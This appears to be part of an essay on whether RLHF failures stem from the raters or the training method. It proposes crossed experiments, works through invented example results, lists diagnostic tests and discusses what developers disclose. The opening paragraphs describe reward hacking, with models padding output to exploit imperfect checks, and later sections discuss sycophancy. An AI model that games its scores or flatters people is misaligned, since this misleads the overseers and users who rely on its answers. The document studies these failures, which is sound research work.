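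A rise in the share of a model's accepted answers that are wrong doesn't always mean that the model is getting worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the answers that a checker accepts into correct and incorrect ones. Suppose training raises the correct ones from 40% to 60% of all answers and the wrongly accepted ones from 5% to 15%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 11% to 20%, even though the model is right more often. The paper counts a case as reward hacking only if acceptance rises while correctness falls. By that standard, the rejected credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment would prove little without the separate quality scores.

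When a model pads its output to satisfy a program, no human rater is involved. The padding comes from optimising hard against an imperfect score, which RLHF also does. A defender of RLHF can reply that a developer could have written a better check, and for any single loophole that is usually true. Anthropic has been repairing and removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour, but it wrote after a series of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance". If so, each repair may work without removing the underlying tendency to exploit imperfect scores.

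### Four models instead of two

Most of these experiments change the raters but keep the training method the same, so they can't show whether better raters would matter as much under a different method. Testing this would require training four models, one for each combination of raters (ordinary or expert) and method (RLHF or an alternative).

Lee and colleagues tested three of the four combinations in a similar design, using AI judges of different sizes instead of human raters. With a small judge, they either fitted a reward model to its comparisons, as usual, or had it score each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. The table shows how often people preferred the trained models' summaries to the starting model's.

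| | Small AI judge | Large AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the judge's comparisons | 68% | 71% |
| Judge scores answers directly | 74% | Not reported |

In direct comparisons between the two small-judge models, people preferred the one trained without a reward model 60% of the time. Here, changing the method seems to have helped at least as much as using a better judge. But that model's judge also gave ratings instead of comparisons, so the form of the feedback may have caused the improvement. Without a figure for the large judge with direct scoring, we can't tell whether it would have gained as much. Ali and colleagues varied both raters and technical settings, but in separate experiments, so their results also don't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

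A proper experiment needs to compare RLHF with a method that uses the same people's judgement differently, such as having them write example answers for the model to imitate.

Any other difference between the four models could confound the comparison, and *Constitutional AI* shows how easily several can arise. All the raters need the same instructions, adapted only where the alternative gives them a different task. Both pools should see the same candidate answers, which should differ in ways that matter. The four models also need the same prompts and starting point.

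An equal budget can mean an equal number of labels, which isolates the quality of the raters, or an equal amount of money, which tests the more practical matter of which raters give a company better results for its spending. Suppose each comparison takes five minutes, and ordinary raters earn $20 an hour while experts earn $100. About $17,000 then buys 10,000 ordinary comparisons or 2,000 expert ones. Judging by Gao and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 is barely enough to fit a useful reward model, so experts could produce worse results for the same money even if each of their labels were much better.

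Optimisation pressure is harder to match because imitation has no reward and usually no KL penalty. Experimenters could compare the models at the same KL divergence from the starting point. Measuring errors throughout each run would be more informative, since one method may reach its best point much earlier than the other.

Finally, the score must come from a source independent of both rater pools, such as an answer key or hidden tests. If experts graded the results, a model trained on experts' ratings would have an unfair advantage. Questions of taste or politics have no such source, so this design can't settle whether the method or the raters are responsible for a chatbot's opinions on them.

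### Two invented results

Suppose someone runs the experiment on medical questions with known answers and gets these error rates.

| | Ordinary raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 30% | 18% |
| Alternative | 20% | 6% |

Expert raters reduce errors by 12 points under RLHF and 14 under the alternative. The alternative reduces errors by 10 points with ordinary raters and 12 with experts. The two effects are nearly additive, since the separate improvements total 22 points and making both changes gains 24. A developer could fairly say that the choice of raters accounts for slightly more of the problem than the method does, and that 6% of answers would still be wrong after both changes.

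Now suppose the results look like this.

| | Ordinary raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 30% | 10% |
| Alternative | 12% | 8% |

Expert raters add 20 points under RLHF but only 4 under the alternative method. Switching to the alternative adds 18 points with ordinary raters but only 2 with experts. A team that hired experts first would blame the raters for nearly the whole problem, while a team that changed the method first would blame RLHF, even though both had measured correctly. Making both changes adds 22 points rather than 38, the sum of the separate gains, because the two changes remove many of the same errors. This could happen if ordinary raters overlooked certain mistakes and only RLHF trained the model to make more of them.

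Averaging the effect of each change hides whether a developer needs to make both. The averages are nearly the same in the two cases. Better raters help by 13 points on average in the first case and 12 in the second, and the alternative helps by 11 and 10. But with the first set of results, a developer should make both changes, while with the second, either one is nearly enough and the cheaper one is the obvious choice.

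Suppose RLHF and an alternative method are each tested with ordinary raters and with experts. If only the raters were at fault, switching to experts would reduce errors under both methods, say from 30% to 10%. If only the method were at fault, switching to the alternative would reduce errors by the same amount with both groups of raters. If no available person could judge the answers, the error rate might stay near 30% in all four combinations.

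The experiment need not be very large. With 1,000 test questions for each model, chance could easily shift the difference between the two rater effects by 4 or 5 points. The 2-point difference in the first table would therefore be indistinguishable from zero, but the 16-point difference in the second would be clear. Training runs also vary, so researchers would need to train each of the four models several times. They could use small open models, though the relative effects of raters and method might differ in a large one.

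### Other tests

Some questions can be answered without all four models. The table gives the main predictions, assuming the developer's instructions and other settings have been ruled out as the cause.

| Test | Raters at fault | Method at fault | Human judgement is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a rater the same question several times | Answers vary, and using the most frequent one reduces errors | Answers are steady and right, but the model still errs | Careful raters repeat the same wrong answer |
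| Have prompt authors and strangers judge the same answers | The authors' choices produce more flattery | Models flatter more than either group's choices would justify | Both groups favour flattery about equally |
| Train with increasingly skilled raters | Errors fall towards zero | Errors level off although the raters keep improving | Even the best available raters make many errors |
| Collect more labels of the same quality | Careless slips average out | Gains soon shrink, even with accurate labels | Shared mistakes remain |

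Asking a rater the same question several times is an easy way to tell random slips from fixed misconceptions. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time. If the errors are random slips, the most frequent of three answers will be right about 90% of the time, and a model trained on those answers should improve. If the errors come from a fixed misconception, three answers are no better than one. The test works only for questions with a right answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that datasets don't reliably identify which rater gave which label, so outsiders often can't run the test on existing data.

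For sycophancy, researchers could test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. The reward model's scores would help explain the result. If raters who didn't write the prompts choose the agreeing answer half the time, a reward model trained on their choices should give agreeing and correcting answers similar scores on average. Much higher scores for agreeing answers would mean that the model had learned something those raters' choices didn't contain.

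Experiments on rater skill need to test more than two levels of it. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and their strong judge on 92%. After training, overall quality had fallen by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. If the trend were a straight line, the decline would disappear at about 99% agreement, or about 96% for science. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that better judging can't solve the problem, although the panel's preference for the original answers when it worked without a checklist is strong evidence that the checklists were at fault too. Two results aren't enough to tell whether the trend is straight or levels off before the decline disappears, so testing a third judge, better than either, would help.

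A developer could compare models trained on the same number of labels from ordinary raters, trained raters, experts and a known answer key. The most reliable labels needn't come from people. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a gold reward model. Any errors that remained with the answer key would come from the method or from too little data. Training on more labels from the answer key would show how much came from each.

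### What developers would have to publish

A company could run all these tests privately, but outsiders can't interpret a chatbot's failures without knowing how the company trained it. Casper and colleagues proposed a list of disclosures in 2023. The list covers most of what critics of the choice of raters would want to know, but leaves out some of what critics of the method would need.

| Detail | What it would help to establish | On the 2023 list? |
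|---|---|---|
| How the company selected and trained its raters | Whether better raters were available | Yes |
| How it chose the examples they judged | Whether they had real alternatives to choose from | Yes |
| What kind of feedback they gave | Whether the data could show strength of preference | Yes |
| Quality checks and agreement between raters | How common careless answers were | Yes |
| How the reward model treated disagreement | Whether training discarded minority views | Yes |
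| The full text of the instructions | Whether raters were only doing as they were told | Not explicitly |
| Anonymous rater numbers and repeated questions | Whether people disagreed with each other or with themselves | No |
| The KL penalty and the stopping point | Whether training amplified a small bias | No |
| The share of training that used people, AI judges and programs | Whether human raters could have caused the failure at all | No |

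The list also includes tests of the reward model and the finished policy, audit results, and plans for dealing with problems after release.

The last row of the table matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers have since begun to mix several kinds of feedback. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents described earlier, all from 2025 and 2026, don't include the information in that row. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of another Anthropic system card, sums up the card's part on training as "Standard training disclosures. No changes." OpenAI disclosed far more in 2022 about how it trained InstructGPT.

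Companies may have commercial reasons for keeping these details private. Casper and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to auditors rather than publishing them, and argue that describing safety measures often doesn't require revealing how to build the system. A company could also publish the four error rates from a crossed experiment on an older model, along with the instructions and the number of labels. Competitors would learn little from this about how to build its latest system.
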